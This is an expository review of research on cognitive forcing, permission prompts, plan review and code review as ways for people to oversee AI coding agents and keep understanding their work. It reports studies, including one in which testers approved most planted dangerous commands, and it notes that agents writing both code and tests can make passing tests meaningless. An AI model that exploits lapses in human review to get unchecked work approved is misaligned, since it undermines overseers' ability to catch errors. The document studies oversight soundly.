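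Lira and colleagues also measured skill, not knowledge of any particular letter. They describe an earlier experiment in which 54 undergraduates wrote essays with AI, with Google or with neither. Those who used AI were less likely to remember a sentence from their essay word for word. A person could become a better writer by reading AI-written letters and still not remember what was in the one they sent.

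Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found that AI improved learning. Undergraduates studied a new topic and wrote an essay, some of them with AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Part of the gain came from AI taking over some of the writing, so that students spent more of their time looking for information, which taught them more about the topic than writing did.

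The July version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* includes a mathematical model of when delegation reduces effort. In the model, a student researches a topic both to write a better essay and to know more. If AI writes the essay, only the second reason remains, and research effort falls by the fraction φQ/(K + φQ), where Q is how much the student cares about the essay, K is how much they care about knowing the topic, and φ is how much knowledge improves the essay. If φ is 0.5, a student who cares equally about the essay and about knowing the topic does a third less research. A student who cares a tenth as much about knowing the topic as about the essay does five-sixths less.

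This may help explain why studies of students make delegation look less harmful than it would be at work. A developer who only wants working discount codes has a K close to zero and, by this formula, almost no reason to investigate once the agent can do the job. Friction could replace some of the missing motivation, but the developer also has a strong incentive to get past it as quickly as possible.

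### Is effort the active ingredient?

Effort alone may not preserve understanding. In a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students who retyped the AI's code spent about 17 minutes on it, almost as long as others spent putting scrambled lines in order. They found retyping physically demanding, and one called it "extremely annoying". Retyping was associated with lower scores than the better techniques, whereas the students who reordered lines scored 54.1. With groups of ten, the study can't settle the matter, but its result agrees with the earlier finding that developers who retyped an assistant's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

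The cover-letter experiments are much larger and support the same conclusion. People who practised alone put in the most effort but learned nothing that lasted until the next day, so effort was not sufficient for learning. It was not necessary either, at least as the researchers measured it through time, keystrokes and people's own ratings, because people who only looked at an example learned more with less effort. These measures may miss much of the hard thinking someone does when they read a letter for a minute and check it against five principles.

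What people pay attention to seems to explain more. Students have to think about what each line does when they reorder lines, but not when they retype them. The rewritten cover letter drew people's attention to the principles they would be tested on. Undergraduates with AI spent more time on information and less on phrasing, and learned more of the information. Students who relied on ordinary ChatGPT for mathematics could focus on the answer without learning the method they needed for the test.

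However, none of these researchers measured attention directly, so whenever a group does well, one can say afterwards that its members attended to the right things, and no result could prove this wrong. A proper test would give people equally long and demanding tasks that differ only in what they have to think about. For example, one group of developers could explain how a change affects refunds while another explains how it affects the layout of the checkout page. If both groups later understood refunds equally well, effort would look more important than attention.

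Effort may also matter indirectly, because people sometimes have to work on a problem before they know what to look for in an answer or example, however clear it is. The councillors who had already written their essays could use the chatbot to find the side of the argument they had missed. Wong and Qiu's students did best when they had ideas of their own to improve. In both cases, an attempt seems to have prepared people to learn from what the AI gave them.

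A well-chosen example might replace a long quiz for the shop's developer. Suppose the agent displays a test order in which a customer buys three £20 items with a 10% discount, pays £54 and returns one item. Before showing what the new code does, the agent asks how much the shop should refund. The developer works out £18 in a few seconds and then sees that the code refunds £20. This takes little effort and directs attention to the fault, but somebody first has to think of testing a refund.

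## Experiments on whether forced thinking helps people catch AI errors

Most research on making people think about AI advice has looked only at whether they catch errors, as the shop's developer does with the £20 refund. Researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they accept it. These experiments use a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before accepting a recommendation, for example by having them give their own answer first.

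### From medical diagnosis to AI advice

Forcing functions come from medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) explains that doctors who misdiagnose a patient often have the knowledge they need but put the information together badly. A doctor in a busy emergency department might think of migraine as soon as a patient mentions a headache, and stop looking for other causes. Medical schools can warn students about such mistakes. A forcing function instead interrupts the doctor at the moment of decision, with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis. The research the paper reviews suggests that interrupting doctors improves accuracy more than warning them does.

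The researchers suspected that people treat AI advice in a similar way, forming a general impression of how good the AI is and following that impression instead of weighing each recommendation. Explanations may not help, because people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

To test forcing functions, Buçinca and colleagues had 199 Americans look at photos of meals. For each meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals because the AI had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. It might miss the rice on a plate, for example, and suggest replacing the carrots. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs:

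- They chose without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI's advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
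| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

*Averages from Buçinca and colleagues. The group without AI saw the same meals but no advice.*

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice. But people without AI did much better, and people with a forcing design still followed the wrong advice about half the time. Those who had to answer before seeing the advice started in the same position as people without AI, so some of them probably had the right answer and then abandoned it.

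### Rejecting good advice

Across all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference. They helped when the AI was wrong, so they must have hurt a little when it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) criticizes them for also reducing reliance on correct advice.

When the advice was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. Forcing thus lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the advice was right, a loss the researchers did not test separately, and raised it by 19 points when the advice was wrong. As a rough estimate from these averages, the gains and losses cancel out when the AI is wrong about one time in five. If an AI were wrong only one time in fifty and the effects stayed the same, forcing would be worthwhile only if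 accepting a bad recommendation did about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true of refunds, but probably not of the wording on a button.

People can reduce their overreliance on AI by rejecting more of its advice, without getting better at judging which advice is right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested whether three changes to AI advice improved people's judgment of when to rely on it. In the study, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. They gave their own answer first, then saw an AI model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with highlighting where the model was uncertain, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some cases, people became more confident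 after deciding wrongly.

Designs that force people to think don't always reduce overreliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of how people use AI models in decisions, mentions research in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse.

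### Who benefits, and who objects

The psychiatric experiment's designs failed particularly with people low in "need for cognition", or enjoyment of thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues had raised this concern in 2021, when they split their participants in half by need for cognition and concluded that forced thinking mostly helped the upper half, who were already better at the task. If so, a company that added forced thinking to its agent might mostly help the developers who needed it least.

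Their evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the main source of carbohydrate by nearly the same amount in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. The gains differed more in the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right. That share rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half but only from 3% to 6% in the lower half, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The researchers tested each half separately but did not test whether the two gains differed.

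It also isn't clear that people who enjoy thinking, those with a high need for cognition, are less likely to overrely on AI in the first place. IE University's *the student brain in the age of generative ai* describes a 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave that links a low need for cognition to more deference to AI. But among Buçinca and colleagues' participants who saw the advice immediately, the half with the higher need for cognition followed wrong advice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half. The lower half followed it less partly because they more often picked a different wrong ingredient.

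According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, participants in the meal experiment disliked being interrupted, but their average ratings fell only slightly. On five-point scales, trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Both differences could be due to chance. The only reliable difference was that people found the forcing designs more complex. Dislike was clearer among people who enjoy thinking, who trusted and liked the AI less with forcing.

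Buçinca and colleagues also found that the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like it less. They describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. But people who notice that an AI keeps making mistakes have good reason to trust it less, so the low ratings may partly result from catching errors. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as healthcare may put up with friction, whereas users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

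### Thinking or just slowing down

Buçinca and colleagues tested each of their forcing designs on about 44 people and found no reliable difference between the designs. Simply making people wait 30 seconds may therefore work as well as making them answer first. If it does, there is little reason to make people put anything into words.

A delay may help people catch AI errors. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) explains that people who see an AI's answer adjust from it, but stop once they reach something plausible because adjusting takes effort. With more time, they may adjust further. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, the researcher Gosline reports that people who faced small delays or prompts to review AI-written content caught more errors without taking much longer. The article groups delays and prompts together, so it doesn't show which helped.

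Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people make decisions with data, wrote in a 2022 blog post that results like these tend to disappoint her. Her first reaction is "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If a pop-up is enough, participants probably weren't deliberating to begin with, and the experiment is little help with the harder problem of people who reason carefully from mistaken beliefs. The shop's developer could study the new code attentively for 30 seconds and still assume that the old refund code uses the discounted price.

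Some replies defended simple interruptions. One commenter recalled driving to work for 45 minutes without paying attention to anything, and pointed out that it is not easy to interrupt oneself. Another thought that stopping to think may be necessary for a better decision but is almost certainly not sufficient. Hullman suggested that researchers use the effect of a simple interruption as a baseline that more elaborate designs have to beat, since it shows how much attention alone can achieve.

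*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) included a baseline of this kind. Its 398 participants each wrote an essay on the four-day week from summaries of four sources. One group could use an ordinary chatbot throughout. A second group started with a teaching version that would not write text for them, and had to articulate a position and at least one argument for it in their draft before they got the ordinary chatbot. A third group also started with the teaching version, but each member was paired with someone in the second group and got the ordinary chatbot after the same amount of time, whatever they had written. The remaining participants had no AI.

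Everyone then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources without using AI. Half misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support. Overall, participants identified only about half of the flawed passages.

People who had to state a position and an argument found flawed passages about as accurately as people who had only had to wait, but they worked faster and were better at identifying the kind of error. Stating an argument may have made them read the sources more closely, so that they needed less time to check a claim. But they had also spent longer on their essays than people with the ordinary chatbot, and total time was similar in all groups, so they may just have hurried through the search for errors. Su and colleagues emphasise that this group had the highest accuracy for the time spent, but working faster does not make an overseer safer if they miss just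 as many errors.

The comparison with the waiting group also has limitations. The researchers recruited that group later, rather than randomly assigning people to it alongside the others. Of its 94 members, 34 finished without ever getting the full chatbot, 14 of them because of a software fault. Both groups also had the teaching version while they waited, which could have prompted some thinking by itself. On average, text copied from the AI made up 47% of the essays written with the ordinary chatbot, compared with 27% when people had to state an argument and 25% when they only had to wait. The delay or the teaching version was apparently enough to make people rely less on the AI's wording.

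### Questions about the AI's plan

Asking people to think about something specific might help more than making them slow down. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with execution plans, the lists of steps that an AI system proposes before it does a task. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

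Three groups of participants had to answer questions about the plan before giving their verdict. The assumptions group selected a step and said what the AI must have assumed, choosing from several options or writing their own answer. The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. The third group answered both kinds of question. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

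For the discount feature, the plan might include the step "Record the discount on the order." The question about assumptions could lead the developer to notice that the plan relies on the refund code checking the order for the discount. The question about what would happen if the step failed would more likely lead them to imagine customers paying full price, which is a reasonable worry but misses the assumption about the refund code.

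Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions version reduced overreliance the most. In the unadjusted results, people who used it accepted fewer faulty plans and drafts than people who used the what-if version, but no group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". These results therefore don't show that asking questions worked better than asking none.

The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions version, 42% for both kinds of question, 52% for no questions and 58% for the what-if version, the reverse of the unadjusted order. It also shows higher accuracy on faulty plans than on sound ones, while the unadjusted scores show the opposite. Most likely, the model predicts error rates and the paper mislabels them as accuracy. In that case,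 adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions questions and 48% with none, a much larger benefit from forced thinking than the unadjusted scores show. However, the paper gives p-values of both .002 and .33 for the difference between these two groups, so it would be unwise to rely on this reading until someone reanalyses the data.

If the assumptions version did help, it may have been because its answer options gave people hints, rather than because people thought harder. An AI model had written the options for each step, so participants could read a statement of what the plan took for granted. The what-if questions came from a fixed template and gave no such hints. The researchers found no difference in overall mental load between the groups, which would make sense if the answer options had spared people some of the thinking.

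Ghosh and colleagues also found that participants rated answering both kinds of question as more helpful than answering either kind alone, even though answering both did not reliably reduce overreliance. They report that participants found the what-if version more helpful than the assumptions version, but that difference could be due to chance. Of 12 people who tried both versions in interviews, six preferred the assumptions version and four the what-if version.

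*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested leaving gaps in the AI's explanation as another way to make people think. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. People with a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but people with a full explanation did better still.

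So withholding information to make people think can be worse than giving it to them. According to *AI Watchdog*, five earlier studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A full explanation of a route makes the route easy to check, because people can add up the distances. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but to find the mistake people had to notice what was missing from the list. People would have to notice an omission to find the refund fault too, because an explanation of the nine changed files could be complete and correct without mentioning the old refund code.

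### Whether any knowledge remains

None of these experiments tested what people knew weeks later. Although a person can catch an error by making one right comparison at the right moment, understanding the work weeks later requires remembering many facts and how they fit together.

A design can therefore help people catch errors without helping them understand the work, or the reverse. Suppose a checklist tells the shop's developer to buy a discounted item, return it and compare the two amounts. The developer sees the wrong refund within a minute and sends the code back, but never learns where the discount is stored. If the tool instead makes the developer spend an hour tracing how a discount reaches the final price, they may still be able to explain it a month later, but they miss the fault because refunds use different code.

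Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, had people make decisions about nutrition with advice from a simulated AI and tested whether they learned anything. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions than people without help, but did not learn. The same was true of people who had to choose before seeing them. People learned only when they got an explanation without a recommendation and had to draw the conclusion themselves.

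The second result is evidence against the idea that answering first is enough, and it differs from the laboratory research on guessing first. Perhaps people who had already chosen just checked whether the AI agreed with them and skipped the explanation. They couldn't do that if the AI gave its reasons without a conclusion. That design would be hard to use with a coding agent, though, because the finished code is itself the conclusion.

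The experiments predate ChatGPT and involved quick choices about food, so they may not be a good guide to long tasks done by agents. Later research gives some support to the idea that the content of an explanation matters for learning, though it isn't a replication. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and others with contrastive explanations, which tell people why the AI chose one option over a plausible alternative. They report that such designs have sometimes supported longer-term learning without making immediate decisions less accurate. However, that learning is skill at a type of decision rather than knowledge of a particular piece of work.

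The two aims also call for different amounts of forced thinking. Because forcing uses up people's time and goodwill, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A later system from the same Harvard group, described in Communications of the ACM, used probe questions to estimate how much a person relied on the AI, and intervened more with those who relied on it heavily. Such targeting makes sense for catching errors. A tool that stopped the developer only at the riskiest five changes in a hundred might prevent most of the harm with a twentieth of the interruptions. But the developer would have thought about only those five, and would know little about the other 95 when one of them caused a problem.

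Asking people to write detailed requests could even make them less careful about errors. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a paper about bias in medical AI, describes research by Solomon in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its recommendations, whether or not these were accurate. This tendency, like the IKEA effect, could make a developer who has written a long request more likely to approve the result.

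## Checkpoints in working agents, and what people do at them

In the experiments on forced thinking, researchers decided when to stop people and what to ask them. Agents that people use at work stop and wait for a response, sometimes dozens of times a day, and the companies that sell them record what people do next. Most of these checkpoints require much less thought than the experiments did.

### Who puts the work into words

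Suppose the shop's developer again types a one-line request for discount codes. Depending on the product and its settings, the agent might involve the developer in any of six ways.

| Checkpoint | What the agent does | What the developer does | Who articulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Shows a command it wants to run | Allows or refuses it | The agent |
| Clarifying question | Asks what to refund when a customer returns a discounted item | Types an answer or picks one | The developer, if they type it |
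| Plan review | Reads the code and lists the steps it intends to take | Approves, rejects or comments | Mostly the agent |
| Written specification | Works from a document of goals, limits and tests | Writes the document or approves a draft | Whoever writes it |
| Jointly edited plan | Proposes steps in a shared document | Rewrites, adds or takes over steps | Both, if the developer edits |
| Teaching mode | Writes most of the code but leaves gaps | Fills the gaps | The developer, for those parts |

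Permission prompts require the least from the developer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long used them by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that can, for example, run a test or delete a folder). Developers therefore couldn't leave a large task running unattended.

Clarifying questions can get much more out of people. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents and analysed 102 Reddit discussion threads. One developer in the paper uses an add-on called "/grill-me", which makes the agent interview them about a feature until it has no more questions. This is close to the approach recommended in the laboratory research, which is to ask specific questions and leave the answers to the person. However,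 the agent chooses the topics, so the interview won't prompt the developer to think about refunds, for example, unless the agent raises them. If the agent also suggests answers, the developer may only have to choose one, as with the goal and task panels.

At a plan review, the agent usually writes the plan and the person approves it. In terms of the generation effect, approving a plan counts as reading it, however careful the person is. A developer who replies "No, store the discount for each item separately" has produced one decision and read the rest.

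People may write long specifications partly because they don't trust the AI to work things out. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to describe a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The professionals gave the colleague general aims and room to explore, but gave the AI exhaustive instructions. One participant kept everything in the colleague's version and added rules for the AI, such as reporting daily on what it had learned and where it was stuck. Nobody carried out the projects or tested what the writers remembered. If people write more because they think AI can't infer what they want, they will probably write less as it gets better at inferring it.

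Developers can also produce a specification while writing hardly any of it themselves. One of the Reddit developers has Claude draft a plan and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, criticise it, and the two "loop till agreement". The plan may be better than one the developer would have written, but the developer has articulated very little of it.

In Cocoa, a research system that Feng, Pu and colleagues presented in 2026, the plan is a shared document. The agent proposes steps, and the user can rewrite them, add others or do a step themselves, both before and during the work. This gives users many chances to articulate what they want, but a user who accepts every step is only reviewing a plan.

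Teaching modes leave part of the work to the user. In Claude Code's learning style, for example, the agent marks small pieces of code for the user to write. Some developers do something similar without a special mode. One on Reddit periodically rewrites a risky function by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". Rewriting it exercises the developer's skill and gives them a close understanding of that function, but not of the others.

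### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so someone who studied every one might also approve 97%.

Anthropic tested what people do when an agent asks permission to run a dangerous command. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

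The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the shop's developer would. Anthropic also had a product reason to publish the result, since it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Repetition may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%. The article doesn't report whether Anthropic randomised how many prompts came before the dangerous one, and people who click quickly may get through more prompts. But even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, which tiredness during the session can't explain. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the commands.

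Researchers have long seen habituation, the tendency to respond less to something as it recurs, in how people treat security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's eye movements and brain activity over a working week and found that attention to warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps also heeded permission warnings less over time. The decline was smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

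People don't ignore every warning, though. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. People evidently can keep heeding a warning if they have reason to take it seriously. An agent's permission prompts give them little reason, because the prompts appear many times a day and usually concern something harmless.

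Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study of usage logs, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

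According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, although The Decoder describes the increase as modest. They may have learned to ignore routine steps and intervene when something looks wrong, which would be better supervision than approving every command. But people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before they became experienced, so the difference may partly reflect who kept using it. The logs also don't show whether users understood the problem when they interrupted the agent.

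In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers outside large organisations. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those it considers risky, leaving the agent to find another way or ask the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. If the remaining prompts are rare and usually matter, people may take them more seriously, as they did with malware warnings. Users also lose about sixty chances a day to see what the agent is doing, though the testers' results suggest that many people weren't using them.

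### Plans get more attention and then stand in for the work

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, are in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, whereas only a specialist may be able to read a shell command. Rejecting a plan is also a convenient way to add something the user forgot to ask for, so the 39% includes changes of mind as well as mistakes that users caught.

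Some developers think hard at this stage. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. One described negotiating with the agent over why the design needed two classes (units of code). Another writes "the crux" of the code without the agent when its plan keeps missing the point, then lets it do the rest. A third compared writing a coherent prompt to writing a story, and said that doing this in the 15 seconds or so people spend on a prompt is a universal challenge.

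Planning may also improve people's understanding. One of the Reddit developers in Park and colleagues' analysis said that planning gave them "a very clear understanding of how the features should work", as well as of the architecture and the technical decisions. Another gives the agent pseudocode, a rough outline of a program in near-ordinary language, partly to make sure that they know the design themselves. These accounts are the most direct testimony that articulating a request preserves understanding in real work, but nobody tested what the developers understood. The researchers also selected the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the sample favours people who think about supervision a lot.

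Both developers wrote or worked out much of the plan, so users who only approve an agent's plan may get less from it. Planning sessions also seem fairly uncommon. When Anthropic put each Claude Code session in a single category, only 14% were mainly planning or exploring, although people may also have planned during sessions it counted as coding.

A good plan can lead people to watch the agent less closely afterwards. Several of the Reddit developers plan carefully so that they can leave the agent alone, in one case "for days without interruption". Park and colleagues added a "wait" stage to their description of supervision because the developers they observed did not always watch the agent. One started planning the next task while waiting, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

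Five of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. Checking a plan is much quicker than checking code, but it works only if the agent followed the plan and the plan covered everything important. A developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan can't capture everything a developer intends, that the agent fills some of the gaps by guessing, and that developers see those guesses only at review. An agent could follow the shop's plan exactly and still leave the refund fault in place, because the plan didn't cover refunds.

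So planning seems to support understanding of the goal and the intended design more than of the result. One interviewed developer said their understanding of the agent's code was "very surface level" because they hadn't written it, and they once spent quite some time trying to change a font size. Another reads and approves every line because colleagues rely on them in meetings to know exactly how the code works. A third released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had also reviewed every line, and said the lines "looked legit".

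These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that were easy to review. Agents now work for much longer without stopping, so each plan has to represent more code.

The lessons people learn from supervising an agent may also end up in files rather than in their own memory. Park and colleagues started from Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automated systems such as autopilots. In its last stage, "learn", the supervisor reflects on what happened and plans better next time. For coding agents, the researchers replaced this stage with "update assets", which means writing the lessons into files that guide the agent. One developer on Reddit keeps a file of mistakes and has told the agent to record them itself. This should improve the agent's work, but in Storey's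 terms it reduces intent debt without necessarily reducing cognitive debt.

### Half an hour to finish or to understand

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched people work with a coding agent and then checked how much they understood, which interviews can't show. The 20 participants were professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, designers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring test that gives applicants several days.

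The instructions explained that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. By default, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. This is like labelling everybody who works over 50 hours a week "likely to leave" and then predicting that label from working hours. The predictions would be almost perfect but useless for identifying who actually leaves. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

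Afterwards, the researchers asked what kind of model people had built, what information it used, what it treated as leaving, and whether they knew about the missing data and the flaw. They also classified how each session had gone:

| How the session ended | Sessions | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In understanding | 7 | 23% | 62% |
| In task completion | 12 | 74% | 52% |

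*Averages from Ma and colleagues. One further participant refused to implement anything.*

All seven participants whose sessions ended in understanding had asked the agent questions or given it detailed criticism when reviewing its work. Three others also asked questions but ended up with a more complete product and less understanding. In these sessions people asked the agent questions, whereas at most checkpoints the agent asks them. Having to think of the question may matter, but the study can't separate this from curiosity or prior knowledge, and five of the seven were experts in data science.

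One designer with little expertise in data science sent only two prompts. The first was the full task, pasted in, and the second was the pasted list of required outputs with a question about whether the product met them. These requests were excellent in length and detail, and the product was 100% complete, but the designer scored zero on understanding. On average, the nine people who began by pasting in the task finished 82% of it, compared with 18% for the five who explored the data and broke the problem into parts.

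The trade-off between finishing and understanding is probably less severe than it appears from these numbers. The researchers didn't count questions about parts a person hadn't built, so people who built less had less to explain. One data scientist earned only one of the eight points for completeness but got full marks for understanding. Another of the seven, a designer, spent the session asking about concepts, built nothing that earned a point, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards. With several days instead of half an hour, the careful participants might also have finished.

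Expertise wasn't enough for people to understand work they had stayed out of. Experts averaged 51% on understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the task to three agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Reading everything didn't make up for a lack of expertise either. One novice kept reading the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". A checkpoint that made this novice spend longer with the code would probably achieve little unless it also helped them work out what to look for.

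### Longer descriptions, thinner reviews

When developers propose a change to shared code, they submit a pull request, which includes a description of the change for reviewers. If using agents made developers describe their changes more fully in their own words, that would be articulation on a large scale. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects began using agents. Descriptions became 76.8% longer. A comparison with 228 developers in projects without agents suggests that the increase was connected with the agents rather than a general trend.

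Awan interprets the increase as developers documenting more, but agents write descriptions too. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 agent-created pull requests from the collection Awan used and found that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot write especially long descriptions. If agents' descriptions were three times as long as developers' own, and agents wrote 38% of the descriptions that developers submitted, the average length would rise by about 76% even if the descriptions developers wrote themselves got no longer.

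The quality of a description wouldn't reveal whether an agent wrote it either. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with 6,618 by people and reports scores of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people on a measure of how well the description matches the individual changes. A developer who submits an agent's description may have read it closely or not at all. To find out whether developers articulated more, researchers would have to know who typed the text, and even then the developer might have copied it.

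Awan also found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened in projects without agents, so agents may not be the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public code of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Review comments per thousand lines have roughly halved since early 2024, for pull requests by people as well as by AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, so they seem to be reviewing as often but commenting less per line. They may be reading less closely, or the changes may have got longer or need fewer corrections.

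*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. It found that people in these projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For pull requests written by people, they skipped review for 8% to 14%, depending on the type of change. The paper suggests that projects save their attention for riskier changes, which is sensible if they judge the risk correctly.

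However, tests may be the wrong place to save it. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct. One argued that people could stop reading the code if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. If the agent writes both the code and the tests and nobody reads either, a pass shows only that the code matches the tests. Someone who reviewed the shop's tests might have noticed in a minute, without understanding how the discount worked, that none covered refunds on discounted orders.

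Public records also leave out a lot of review. Watanabe and colleagues found that half of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex reached a decision within about a minute. Nobody can review a large change that fast, but the developers may already have read it in Codex before submitting it.

### What people say they want to keep

In a survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) had 289 American adults each rate nine of 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional matters. They were less willing if they thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling. In their comments, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

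People can have the final say by clicking "approve" without understanding the work. Their preferences for involvement are also a poor guide to what they will do. Ma and colleagues asked participants how much they involve themselves when they work with AI, and compared the answers with their behaviour on a task. Seven of the 12 novices did less than they had claimed, and none did more. Part of the gap may be because they described their usual work but were then given an unfamiliar task. Even so, if a company asked its staff whether they supervise their agents closely, some could say yes when they don't.

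Some people want friction at the start of a project. The professionals who wrote specifications for Petridis and colleagues wanted an AI that would examine their goals, point out ambiguities and push back on unclear requests before starting. They were describing an ideal assistant for a project they didn't have to deliver. But they disliked having to foresee every misunderstanding, and answering a few good questions might take less effort than writing an exhaustive specification. People might accept this kind of friction because it improves the agent's work, whether or not it helps them remember anything.

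### Ten minutes a day

Because people's time is limited, their choice of checkpoint matters. If the shop's developer has ten minutes a day, they can answer sixty permission prompts at ten seconds each or make two written predictions at five minutes each. For each prediction, they choose a risky change, write down what it will do to orders, payments and refunds, and then compare what they wrote with the agent's code.

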